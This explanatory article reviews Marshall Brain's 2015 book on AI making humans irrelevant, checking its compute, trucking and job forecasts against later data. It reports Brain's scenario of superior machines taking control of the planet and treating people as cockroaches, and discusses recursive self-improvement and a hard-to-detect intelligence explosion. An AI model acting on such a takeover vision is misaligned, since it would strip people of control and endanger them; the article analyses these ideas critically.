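# Marshall Brain's The Second Intelligent Species: the argument that machines will make humans irrelevant

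## The book, its author and its reception

*The Second Intelligent Species: How Humans Will Become as Irrelevant as Cockroaches* is a short book about artificial intelligence for general readers by the American writer Marshall Brain, who published it in April 2015. Brain argued that engineers would soon build conscious machines, that these machines would quickly outgrow their makers, and that humans would then no longer matter to the planet's future. He expected ordinary automation to put tens of millions of people out of work before that happened, and half of the book's ten chapters deal with jobs, wealth and what a society could do for the unemployed.

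### Marshall Brain

Brain, who died in November 2024 at 63, made his name by explaining technology to people who knew little about it. He studied electrical engineering at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and computer science at North Carolina State University, where he taught computer science from 1986 to 1992. He also wrote programming manuals. In 1998 he started the website HowStuffWorks as a hobby. Discovery Communications bought it in 2007 for $250 million, according to the interviewer Nikola Danaylov (2015), in *Marshall Brain*. Brain then presented two television series for the National Geographic channel and returned to North Carolina State, where he directed the Engineering Entrepreneurs Program.

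Brain's writing on robots goes back to 2003, when he published the novel *Manna*. It opens in a fast-food restaurant where a computer program gives the staff their orders through headsets. Similar programs spread through the service industries, and most people lose their jobs. The narrator ends up in a government housing block until he gets the chance to move to Australia, where everyone has access to what the machines produce. Alongside the novel, Brain wrote a series of nonfiction essays called Robotic Nation, which made the same case.

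The third essay in the series, *Robotic Freedom*, proposes remedies. *Tell Your Friends about Robotic Freedom*, a page on Brain's website, explains that the essay and the novel *Manna* share a goal but differ in method. The essay proposes an equal yearly stipend for every citizen, while the novel proposes an equal share of the robots' output. In October 2003, Brain presented the optimistic side of the idea to a wider audience in a commentary, *Relax, Wage Slaves*, which described automated gas pumps and supermarket checkouts as the first signs of the change. Other writers on the economics of robots took notice. *Getting Paid in Our Jobless Future* discusses the essay alongside the views of the economist Robin Hanson, who would rather tax software copies of human minds than forbid them to compete for jobs.

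### What the book contains

The Kindle edition came out on 7 April 2015 and has 205 pages, according to Goodreads. Reviewers there say it includes all of *Manna*, so the new book fills only part of those pages. Brain also put all ten chapters on his website for free.

The table of contents of Brain's *The Second Intelligent Species* begins with the human species and the rise of its successor. Chapter 3 covers the growth of computing power. Chapters 4 to 8 are about truck drivers, computer vision (software that identifies objects and scenes from camera images), the concentration of wealth, the basic income, and the choice between "perpetual vacation" and "welfare dormitories" for people without jobs. Chapter 9 is about the morality of robots, and the last chapter is about why nobody has found extraterrestrials.

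Brain begins with the observation that hydrogen, given enough time, turns into people. He then imagines an alien ship the size of a small continent arriving in orbit. Its crew interview every human being on Earth, from janitors and nurses to warlords and billionaires, and compare what they heard. They find about three billion people in extreme poverty, thousands of nuclear warheads ready to launch and a mass extinction that nobody is trying to stop, and they conclude that the species looks insane. The story prepares for chapter 2, where Brain repeats much of the aliens' criticism, this time with a machine built by people as the outside observer.

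The "second intelligent species" of the title is a machine, which Brain describes as "a sentient, conscious, engineered intelligence" that will first equal human intelligence and then exceed it. Humans are the first such species. To illustrate their lead over other animals, he uses the example of getting to Albuquerque by car with directions on an iPad. No amount of training would enable a chimpanzee, a dolphin or a crow to do this, but a 16-year-old can do it without much difficulty and knows to ask someone when stuck.

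The errand tests general competence, such as reading a map, obeying traffic laws and keeping to a goal for several days. Consciousness is a separate matter, but Brain expects the same machine to have both, and to appear on talk shows and demand the rights of a person. He does not use this definition consistently. In the chapter on wealth, he writes that people are creating a second intelligent species that competes with them "in every job category", but there he means shelf-stacking and cleaning robots, which do not need to be conscious to take a job. A Goodreads reviewer wrote in 2025 that "second intelligent species" simply means "AI".

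Brain uses "irrelevance" to mean that humans no longer matter to the work, the decisions or the future of the world. He describes how this happens as a series of software releases. The first conscious machine is roughly a person's equal. Version 2.0 sees people as we see chimpanzees, version 3.0 sees them as we see birds or squirrels in the yard, and version 4.0 sees them as we see cockroaches.

Brain's comparison of people to cockroaches is harsher than his forecast. He points out that people kill cockroaches without a second thought, and he imagines a historical footnote about humanity that ends with the words "Now extinct". Yet at the end of the same chapter he expects the machines to restrain people humanely. Irrelevance in his sense therefore need not mean being killed, though his imagery keeps suggesting it.

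Put in order, the argument of the whole book runs as follows:

1. Machines will reach human-level intelligence and become conscious. The human brain shows that such a thing is possible, companies profit from every step towards it, and each generation of machines helps engineers to build the next.
2. Jobs will disappear before that. Simpler machines, above all ones that can see, will replace drivers, shop workers and builders.
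3. The money that used to pay those workers will go to executives and shareholders, and wealth will concentrate further.
4. A basic income, meaning a regular payment to every member of society with no requirement to work, could prevent the suffering.
5. Conscious machines will arrive in any case and surpass people. They will develop a strict ethical system and, acting on it, take control of the planet.
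6. The same thing happens wherever intelligence evolves, which is Brain's explanation for the absence of alien visitors.

Brain is vague about when the first step will happen, but he calls it inevitable. In chapter 2 he allows 5 years or 30, which from 2015 means any time between 2020 and 2045, and in chapter 3 he writes of "a decade or three". In his account, politics affects only the middle steps. Voters can decide whether the unemployed live in comfort or in dormitories, but he ends the economic chapters by insisting that the second intelligent species will come whatever they choose.

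### Text carried over from earlier essays

Much of the economic half of the book was already on Brain's website. Chapter 7 is a lightly edited version of *Basic Income*, an essay that Brain (2014) wrote for a question-and-answer session on the discussion site Reddit and dated 15 September 2014. Both texts open with the same paragraph about the goals of the human species and then describe the same imaginary society of one million working adults. The essay mentions a "forthcoming book", so he was probably working on both at once.

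The changes are small. The cheapest food in the imaginary society costs $200 a month in the essay and $100 in the book. The book drops a remark that the rich are creating a "plutocracy" and the claim that many Americans are out of work mainly because there are too few jobs. In the chapter, Brain still gives the population of the United States "as of today", with a note that he looked the figure up on 15 September 2014. One item in a list of threatened occupations appears twice in a row, once with the essay's pointer to Reddit and once without, which looks like a pasting error.

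The older borrowing matters more to the book's forecasts. Chapter 6 opens with new material about the iPad, which Brain expected to end the trade in paper charts for pilots, and then reuses long stretches of his essay *Robotic Freedom*. Chapter 8 comes almost entirely from the same essay, including its passage on J. K. Rowling, who wrote the first Harry Potter book while on public assistance. The essay dates from 2003, since it describes automated checkouts arriving "in 2003" and cites a *Time* article from August of that year, although Brain was still adding examples in March 2004. The book therefore presents predictions that were about twelve years old as a view of the future from 2015. Brain left some of them unchanged and removed the dates from others.

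| Subject | Essay of 2003 | Book of 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Robots enter the job market in large numbers | "within a decade or so" | "within a decade or so" |
| Fully automated shops | around 2020 | in the "not-too-distant" future |
| Robots do every task essential to survival | probably within 50 years, certainly within 100 | "soon" |
| Social Security and Medicare could collapse | as early as a decade from now | as early as a decade from now |
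| Americans earning under $14 an hour "today" | 60 percent | 60 percent |

The first row matters most for judging the book as a forecast. "A decade or so" from 2003 ended around 2013, and no wave of robots had appeared in the shops. Brain repeated the phrase word for word in 2015, which moved the date to about 2025, without telling the reader that it had changed. He had treated *Manna* in a similar way. The story originally gave years from 2010 to 2050, but these were removed from the online version in March 2012.

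Brain did update some details. He removed Borders and Circuit City, which had since gone out of business, from the list of retailers about to automate, and raised the figure for Walmart's workforce from 1.3 million to about 2 million. One revision changes the argument. In 2003 he was willing to suppose that the economy might invent new jobs for displaced workers, but warned that each of them would still face a year or more of turmoil. In 2015 he called new jobs "highly unlikely" because, he argued, the machines would compete for those too.

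That sentence is also one of the few places where the economic chapters mention the second intelligent species. Most of the others are in two transitional passages, a paragraph near the start of chapter 7 and the last lines of chapter 8. Brain had worked out his argument about jobs and wealth years earlier without including conscious machines, and whether it is right doesn't depend on them.

### Reception

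The fullest public discussion of the book in its first year was Danaylov's 82-minute interview with Brain, posted on the website Singularity Weblog on 14 August 2015. Danaylov was a sympathetic host and thought *Manna* "quite ahead of its time" in foreseeing technological unemployment. They discussed the cockroach metaphor, logic and ethics, the simulation of the human brain, the role of language and vision in building AI, and the idea of "marrying off" Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to Watson, the IBM system that had beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy*. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which counted Brain among its fellows, republished the announcement of the interview a day later as *We're approaching humanity's make or break period* (2015).

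Local media in North Carolina focused on the book's argument about jobs. The *Charlotte Observer* ran an article headlined "Do Robots Own Your Future?" in December 2015, and the Charlotte radio station WFAE had Brain as a guest on 4 February 2016. The station's description of the programme repeats the book's warning that robots will eliminate jobs "in startling numbers", but doesn't mention the machines' takeover of the planet. WFAE aired the same recording again that December as *NC State Futurist Marshall Brain On 'The Second Intelligent Species' (Rebroadcast)* (2016). Brain later surveyed threats to humanity in *The Doomsday Book* (2020).

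Readers liked the book moderately well. On Goodreads, 129 people have rated it and 14 have written reviews. The average rating is about 3.8 out of five stars, and 70 percent of raters gave it four or five. The sample is small and consists of people who chose to read a book on this subject. The Kindle edition includes the novel *Manna*, so the ratings also reflect the novel. One early reviewer nearly gave up during the nonfiction but was won over by the story.

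Those who praised the book mostly liked its clarity and its discussion of inequality and basic income. A reviewer in February 2016 objected that Brain treats Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every 18 to 24 months, as if it were as dependable as gravity. The same reviewer questioned how anyone could call machine consciousness inevitable when nobody understands human consciousness. Another reviewer, in October 2015, agreed with Brain about unemployment but doubted that a superintelligence would arrive at morality through logic alone, given how often people have reasoned their way to atrocities. That reviewer also noted that Brain frequently cites Wikipedia.

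Reviewers disagreed about the book's originality. In 2020, one called it superficial and accused Brain of repeating *Manna* and Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, a 2005 book about machines overtaking human intelligence, without citing Kurzweil. But the reader who complained in 2025 about the phrase "second intelligent species" credited Brain with original thinking in a book published well before the current AI boom.

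## Why Brain expects machines to overtake people

Brain calls the arrival of conscious machines inevitable. His case has four premises. The first three come from the book's second chapter, "The Rise of the Second Intelligent Species", and the fourth comes from chapter 3.

1. The human brain produces intelligence and consciousness, so both are possible, and researchers will one day replicate them.
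2. Employers save money when machines replace human labour, so companies will keep paying for the research.
3. Better machines help engineers to build still better machines, so progress speeds up.
4. Cheap computers will match the processing power of the brain within a few decades.

Brain gets the word "guaranteed" from the first premise. He compares machine consciousness to powered flight, which people had never managed until the Wright brothers did. The comparison supports the claim that conscious machines are possible, but it doesn't help predict when they will arrive, because throughout human history, birds had been proof that flight was possible. The premise also depends on the assumption that a computer can do whatever neurons do. Many researchers accept this, but the existence of brains does not prove it.

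The second premise explains why so much money goes into AI, but it is weaker as a reason to expect consciousness. Brain suggests that Google might build a conscious machine to improve its search results, but people who use a search engine want good answers and don't need it to have feelings. A company looking for cheap labour would also have good reason not to build a machine that demands the rights of a person.

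Brain supports the third premise with the history of chip design. Intel's 8080 processor of 1974 had about 3,500 transistors, and engineers laid out each one by hand, cutting small pieces of plastic and arranging them on sheets as big as tabletops. These chips ran software that made the next generation easier to design, and by 2015 chips had billions of transistors. He expects machine intelligence to improve in the same way, with each generation helping to design the next.

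### The forecast from Moore's law

Brain is more definite about when machines will become conscious in the fourth chapter, *The Aborted Trucker Riots*, than in the two before it. He suggests about 2040 and says that 30 to 40 years is the likely maximum, which moves his latest date from 2045 to 2055. He supports only the 2040 date with a calculation.

Brain assumes that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ (one quadrillion) operations per second. He expects a typical home computer to perform 10¹² operations per second in 2020. If that speed doubles every two years, it grows about 1,000-fold in 20 years, so a $1,000 home computer would reach 10¹⁵ operations per second in 2040.

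Brain's starting point is too low by his own account. In the same chapter, he reports that home computers had passed 10¹² by 2015 and that the fastest consumer graphics cards were approaching 10¹³. Starting from 10¹³ in 2015, computing power has to grow only 100-fold, which takes between six and seven doublings, or about 13 years. That moves the date to 2028.

The growth rate Brain assumes is probably too high. The Intel chips he lists went from about 3 million transistors in 1993 to 42 million in 2000, doubling in less than two years. They then took until 2015 to reach 1.4 billion, doubling about every three years. Clock speed, the other trend he relies on, rose 25-fold between 1993 and 2000 but only 2.6-fold in the next 15 years. He admits that ordinary silicon chips may reach a limit, but trusts engineers to get around it with stacked chips, graphene or quantum computing.

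The answer for consumer hardware of 2025 and 2026 depends on the precision of the arithmetic. The table shows two graphics cards that Nvidia released in January 2025.

| Card | Launch price | 32-bit operations per second | Advertised peak for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | $1,999 | 1.05 × 10¹⁴ | 3.35 × 10¹⁵ |
| RTX 5080 | $999 | 5.6 × 10¹³ | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ |

The launch prices come from PC Gamer's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090*, and the 32-bit speeds from 3DTested's *Nvidia announces RTX 5090 for $1,999, 5070 for $549*. A 32-bit number carries about seven significant digits. The last column counts much less precise arithmetic. According to HMC-Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs*, the larger card reaches its peak with 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 different values, and only when the chip can skip many of the zeros in a calculation. Without skipping zeros, the peak halves to 1.68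 × 10¹⁵.

By its advertised figure, the $999 RTX 5080 passed Brain's threshold of 10¹⁵ operations per second 15 years early. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls short by a factor of about 18. The advertised figure is for less precise arithmetic, which is a fair measure for some purposes because many AI models run well on it, but it exaggerates the improvement since 2014. If Brain's figure for 2014 graphics cards was for 32-bit arithmetic, the fastest consumer cards became about ten times faster in ten years, doubling roughly every three years. At that pace, a $999 card would reach 10¹⁵ in 32-bit arithmetic in the late 2030s. Brain's date of 2040 looks reasonable on this measure, but only because his low starting point and high growth rate roughly cancel out.

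A recent price rise also counts against Brain's claim that computers get faster and cheaper per computation "every year, without fail". By September 2026 a new RTX 5090 cost about $5,000 in North America, two and a half times its launch price, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000* (2026). The site blamed demand from the AI industry.

### How much computing power the brain needs

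The figure of 10¹⁵ is uncertain. The most thorough attempt to check it is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that drew on conversations with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. He considered 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is necessary at under 10 percent.

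The main range comes from counting signals between neurons. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between them. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), a summary of the study, Carlsmith assumes that each neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times per second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to model the effect of each signal, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

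Other methods give less consistent results. One is to estimate the computing power needed to replace the retina, the light-sensitive layer of the eye, and scale up to the whole brain. An older estimate of the retina's processing gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ operations per second for the whole brain, while recent neural-network models of the retina give 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith compares estimating the brain's computing power to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough, but a better design might need fewer.

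At Brain's growth rate, each factor of ten takes almost seven years. The uncertainty about the brain therefore moves his date by decades:

| Operations per second needed | Starting from 10¹² in 2020 | Starting from 10¹³ in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2027 | 2015 |
| 10¹⁵ (Brain's figure) | 2040 | 2028 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2053 | 2042 |
| 10²¹ | 2080 | 2068 |

Besides speed, a computer would also need enough memory. Carlsmith cites the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, whose simulation of the brain would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all its synapses. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so he regenerated the simulated anatomy at every step. The home computer Brain predicts for 2040 would have a tenth of that memory. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, about 1/300,000 of what the simulation needed.

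### From hardware to a mind

Brain moves quickly from the claim that computers will be fast to the claim that they will think. He writes that once a desktop machine has the processing power of a human brain, the rise of the second intelligent species is "imminent". He notes that robots still lack vision and general intelligence, and expects "advanced AI software" to supply both.

Brain's own figures show that enough computing power does not by itself produce a mind. He says that Google already had millions of computers. If each performed only 100 billion operations per second, one million of them would reach 10¹⁷, enough for 100 human brains by his estimate. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, reached 4 × 10¹⁷ by 2020. Neither Google's computers nor Fugaku became a mind, because nobody had the software. Carlsmith attaches the same caveat to his own estimates, warning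 that the right software "may be very hard to create".

Brain describes two ways to build a conscious machine. First, somebody might invent algorithms for consciousness that aren't based on the brain. Chess programs similarly beat strong human players by searching through possible moves and scoring the resulting positions, which is nothing like how those players think. The second way is to copy the brain, using artificial neurons wired as the real ones are, and then improve the copy. He points to publicly funded brain research programmes in the United States and Europe. He says there may be other approaches but doesn't describe any.

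Learning from large amounts of data was the approach that worked. Engineers start with a network of simple units joined by connections of random strength. They feed in an example, measure how far the network's output is from the right answer, and adjust all the strengths slightly to reduce the error. For a language model, the example is a piece of text and the task is to predict what comes next. After an enormous number of repetitions, the network can do things that nobody programmed into it. Carlsmith describes training as turning computing power and data into software that people would not know how to write directly.

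This method combines parts of both of Brain's routes. Its units are loosely modelled on neurons, but nobody copies the wiring of an actual brain, and the results are judged by performance, as chess programs are. Brain came close to the idea when he imagined a version of IBM's Watson that had read the entire internet. But he thought of the internet as a store of facts for a machine that was already intelligent, and didn't foresee that the intelligence itself could come from processing the text.

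Learning also changes which hardware matters, because training a system takes far more computation than using it. In Carlsmith's example, an image-recognition network needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but needed about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. The ratio varies between systems, but if it held for a machine that uses 10¹⁵ operations for one second of human-level thought, Brain's $1,000 computer of 2040 would need about 32 years to train it. Companies avoid the wait by training in data centres, so the price of a home computer is a poor guide to when such a machine will first exist.

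Brain treats intelligence and consciousness as a single event, but intelligence is the ability to solve problems and reach goals, while consciousness means having experiences. A machine could conceivably be intelligent without being conscious. His existence proof best supports machine consciousness if the machine copies the brain, the organ known to be conscious. A machine that gets the same results by a different method, as in the chess model, may lack whatever makes brains conscious. The same is true of systems that learn from data, whose abilities don't settle whether they experience anything.

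Much of Brain's argument holds despite this objection. To make people irrelevant to work and decisions, machines have to be more capable than people, but they don't have to be conscious. Consciousness matters mainly to his account of a machine that demands rights, and perhaps to his account of one that develops its own morality.

### Why the machines would not stay equal to people

Brain gives three reasons why a machine that equals a person will soon be far ahead. First, machines can take in more knowledge. Watson beat the best human *Jeopardy* players after its builders loaded it with about a million pages, and a successor could take in the whole internet, of which any person knows only a tiny fraction. Second, a company that has built one Watson can make a million more, while each human takes 20 years to grow up and learn. Third, machines steadily improve. Watson's computers filled a room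 when it won, but within a few years engineers could pack equal power into a box small enough to carry under one arm. Brain therefore expects machines twice as good as a human, then four times as good, and so on.

AI systems already have the first two advantages. Developers train them on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and run many copies at once. "All knowable things" is an exaggeration, though, since the internet contains what people have already written down, and new knowledge often requires experiments in the physical world. The third reason is weaker, because doubling a computer's speed lets it finish the same reasoning in half the time but doesn't make the reasoning twice as good.

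Brain argues that the machines will redesign themselves. A human scientist can't rewire her own brain to see what happens, but a machine researcher could run a thousand artificial brains, change the wiring of some, add neurons to others and keep whatever works.

Brain describes machines advancing from version 1.0, a person's equal, to version 4.0, which sees people as cockroaches. He doesn't date the versions or say how much more intelligent each is than the last. For the steps between, he compares people to chimpanzees and birds, and these comparisons are about status as much as intellect. Humans keep chimpanzees in zoos and nature reserves and would never let them drive or rent a flat. They like birds well enough but kill pigeons that get in the way. The steps therefore describe growing contempt as well as growing ability, and whether greater ability leads to contempt depends on the machines'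 morality.

### The feedback loop in 2026

How quickly the machines could improve from one version to the next depends mostly on the third premise, which the history of chips only partly supports. Design software made better chips possible, but by Brain's own figures the doubling time grew longer after 2000. A real feedback loop can keep progress going as the remaining problems get harder without speeding it up.

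By 2026 AI developers had begun to measure how much AI was contributing to its own development. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, estimated that Claude had led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude led a task if it did most of the work from a general instruction while humans supervised. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of it, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

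Anthropic got these figures by collecting about 15,000 tasks from internal work records and sorting them into categories. According to IT之家, Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. The ratings therefore came from the company's own product, but the rise since February is still striking, and it is the sort of change we would expect if Brain's premise is right.

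A month later, Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, was more cautious. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but humans remained involved. Yet The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

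Anthropic's and Google's findings are compatible, because the share of work that AI leads is a different measure from the speed of the whole project. If 26 percent of a project's working time were eliminated and the rest took as long as before, the project would finish only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Amdahl's law says that the parts of a process that stay slow limit the gain from speeding up the others. Human review became this kind of bottleneck at Anthropic when Claude began to produce more code than people could check, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

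Researchers disagree about how much more productive Anthropic's staff would have to become to double the overall speed of AI progress. Anthropic estimated that the gain would have to be about ten times larger than the one it had observed, which implies roughly 40-fold. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, offers a guess of about fivefold. If the lower figure is right, an acceleration like the one Brain describes could be close.

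*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that an extreme "intelligence explosion" would be hard to detect or rule out beforehand. It noted that almost all the useful data came from what companies chose to release. Anthropic has said it plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data so they can monitor figures like the 26 percent.

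## Job losses, concentrated wealth and the basic income

Brain's economic chapters cover the workers who lose their wages, then the executives and shareholders who keep the savings. After that, he proposes a way to share the money.

### Truck drivers

Brain thought truck drivers would lose their jobs first because self-driving technology already worked and drivers are expensive. By August 2012, Google's self-driving cars had covered more than 300,000 miles on public roads. They used radar, detailed maps and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The equipment still cost more than the car in 2015, but he expected the price to fall. A driverless truck needs no wages, health insurance or sleep, so he thought companies would switch as soon as they could. In the last chapter, *Why aren't there any Extraterrestrials?*, he predicts that the more than one million Americans who drive tractor-trailers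 will very likely all lose their jobs "in the next decade or two", which means between 2025 and 2035.

Brain expects the drivers to be angry enough to riot, but he thinks any protest will fail. He bases this prediction on the Occupy movement of 2011. Police in riot gear would outnumber the marchers, television would show only the most extreme of them, and phone surveillance would help the authorities find the organizers. Even if the truckers shut down Washington for two weeks, they would eventually go home, and driverless trucks would still be cheaper.

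This last argument would hold even if the police were gentle and the press friendly, but it leaves out the law. A state can keep driverless trucks off its roads no matter how cheap they are. Popa (2026) reported in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that California issued its first permits to test them in August 2026, days after the Teamsters, the truckers' union, sued to have the rules repealed.

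Texas has moved faster, and some trucks on its roads have no backup driver (Mogg, 2026, *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks*). One developer, Aurora, had driven 440,000 autonomous miles by June 2026 and had agreed to supply a freight company with 500 trucks (Paxton, 2026, *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*). A long-haul driver covers roughly 100,000 miles a year, so Aurora's total equaled a year's work for four or five drivers.

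American trucking companies employed about 1,464,000 people in March 2026, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Truck Transportation* (2026). This was the lowest number in eight years, FreightWaves reported in *Truck transportation jobs running at an 8-year low*, but driverless trucks were far too few to explain the decline. Average hourly pay for non-supervisory staff had risen from $29.30 to $31.94 in three years, or 9 percent before inflation. Paxton describes companies finding it increasingly hard to hire drivers.

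The early end of Brain's range has therefore passed without mass unemployment among truckers. The late end would require production of driverless trucks to grow very fast. Aurora's manufacturing partner aims to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). If it built 1,000 in 2027 and doubled its output every year, it would have built more than 500,000 by the end of 2035. That might be enough to replace a million drivers, since a driverless truck can run day and night.

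### Robots that can see

Brain expects far larger losses once robots can see. In chapter 5, *How Computer Vision Systems will Destroy Jobs*, he points out that shops, restaurants, hotels and building sites run much as they did in 1950, with people stocking shelves, cleaning toilets and laying bricks. These tasks aren't especially difficult, but they require sight, and he calls vision the "one key technology" holding back their automation. He expects tens of millions of Americans to lose their jobs within a few years of it becoming affordable.

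| Type of job | Jobs Brain expects the US to lose |
|---|---|
| Retail | 15 million |
| Manufacturing | 10 million |
| Construction | 6 million |
| Fast food | 3 million |
| Teaching | 3 million |
| Cleaning | 2 million |
| Driving | 1 to 2 million |
| **Total** | **40 to 41 million** |

The total is more than a quarter of the 141.4 million payroll jobs in the United States in April 2015, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employees on nonfarm payrolls by industry sector and selected industry detail* (2015). Some of the jobs don't belong on a list about vision, because Brain expects online courses to replace teachers and says that cameras play only a small role in self-driving cars. Without teachers and drivers, 36 million jobs remain. His figure for retail covers nearly everyone in the industry, including managers and pharmacists.

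Computer vision improved sooner than Brain expected, but retail jobs have not disappeared. He wrote in 2015 that no computer could look at a farm and pick out the barn, the horse and the man's hat. Neural networks could already name the objects in many photographs by then, and AI models now routinely describe such scenes. American retailers still employed more than 15 million people in 2025. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that they cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, about 0.04 percent of that total.

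One reason may be that robots also need hands. Brain mentions in passing that a shop robot would need "decent dexterity", but then treats vision as the only obstacle. His own example of fitting a wiring harness into a car shows the difficulty, because the worker has to handle flexible cables as well as see them.

Brain also got the order of automation partly wrong. AI advanced fastest in code and mathematics, which require neither eyes nor hands. In his story about the iPad, programmers are the ones who gain jobs, but by 2026 Anthropic's Claude was writing more code than the company's staff could check. He expected successors to IBM's Watson to take work from doctors, lawyers and accountants, but he left those professions out of his total.

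Brain's own example of a job already lost to computers is answering directory enquiries, which depended on hearing rather than sight. Computers took it over in stages. First they greeted the caller and read out the number, so the human operator only had to interpret the request. Then speech recognition did that too.

### Job compression and the concentration of wealth

In chapter 6, *The Concentration of Wealth*, Brain uses paper flight charts to explain why new technology destroys more jobs than it creates. Until 2010, he writes, American pilots had to carry large paper charts printed by the Federal Aviation Administration. The agency ran a printing plant with dozens of employees, and hundreds of small shops sold the charts. Other companies supplied the paper, ink, presses and forklifts. Then a few small companies put the charts on the iPad, where they were easier to update and could show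 the pilot's position. Brain expected the plant to close and the shops to lay off staff, while the app companies hired a handful of programmers. He calls this "job compression" and estimates that about ten jobs disappear for each one created.

The ratio is a guess, since Brain never counts the programmers. It also leaves out what pilots do with the money they save on charts. If they spend it on flying lessons or restaurant meals, they help pay for jobs outside mapmaking.

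A company takes in money from customers and pays it out to suppliers, employees, executives and shareholders. If Walmart replaced one million of its roughly two million workers with robots, Brain argues, the money once spent on their wages could only go "upward toward the executives and shareholders". He expects this to speed up the existing concentration of income. In the 1960s the richest fifth of American households received about 40 percent of all income, and by 2000 they received about half. He predicts that their share will rise to 60 percent and then move towards 70.

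But companies can also pass their savings on to customers. Brain expects all the large retailers to automate at about the same time, and competition between them would push prices down. In the chapter on truckers, he himself describes cheaper shipping as the main benefit of driverless trucks. How much of the savings reaches shareholders therefore depends on how strongly companies compete. The richest fifth's share of income has so far risen only slightly, to about 52 percent in 2023, according to the Census Bureau.

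### Whether new jobs will appear

The forecast depends on Brain's claim that displaced workers will find no other work. As evidence, he points out that the American economy added about 25 million jobs from 1970 to 1985 and 35 million from 1985 to 2000, but only 10 million from 2000 to 2015, a period with two serious recessions.

Job growth then recovered. In November 2026 the unemployment rate was 4.0 percent, or 6.9 million people, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). These figures imply that roughly 165 million Americans had work, up from about 149 million in April 2015. The economy therefore added about twice as many jobs per year as in the period that worried Brain. The share of people aged 16 and over who had a job was 59.3 percent, the same as the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in the month the book came out.

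The most recent numbers are weaker. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, and revisions took another 78,000 off the job totals for the two previous months, according to PBS News in *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The labour force had shrunk by a million in a year, according to Rainey. Brain warned that the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, and the decline could be an example. But retirement and lower immigration also shrink the labour force, and an economist Rainey quotes concluded that most people who wanted a job already had one.

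The economist David Autor explained why automation had not caused lasting mass unemployment in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, published in the same year as Brain's book. Machines usually replace some of the tasks in a job, which makes the remaining tasks more valuable. They also lower costs, so customers buy more, and people spend their higher incomes on new goods and services. In one of his examples, the number of bank tellers in the United States rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010, even as cash machines spread across the country. Each branch needed fewer tellers, so banks could afford to open more branches, and the tellers spent more of their time selling financial products.

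Farming is the largest precedent for job losses to machines. It employed 41 percent of American workers in 1900 and 2 percent in 2000, by Autor's figures, and other industries absorbed the displaced workers. *As artificial intelligence and robotics advance* (2023), a book chapter in favour of a basic income, accepts this history but warns that AI threatens routine work in many industries at once, including jobs that require a degree.

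The economic case that AI could break the pattern is clearest in Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for the research group Epoch AI. Barnett considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as technology that can replace human workers in every task, including tasks that don't exist yet. He starts from a standard model of the economy:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ

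Y is total output, A is the level of technology, L is the amount of labour and K is capital, such as factories and roads. The exponents a and b are positive and add up to 1 or less. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is a × A × Lᵃ⁻¹ × Kᵇ. Because a is less than 1, the wage falls when L rises while A and K stay the same.

AGI would act like an enormous increase in L, the supply of labour. With a at 0.6 and b at 0.4, if machines multiply L by ten while technology and capital stay the same, wages fall by about 60 percent. If capital also grows tenfold, wages return to their starting level, and better technology could push them higher. But nobody can manufacture more land, so Barnett expects its scarcity to push wages down in the long run. He puts the chance that wages fall below what a person needs to survive at about one in three within 20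 years and two in three within 100.

Economists often reply that people will always have a comparative advantage, meaning some task at which their disadvantage relative to machines is smallest. Barnett accepts this but points out that it guarantees only that people will have some work, which could pay too little to buy food.

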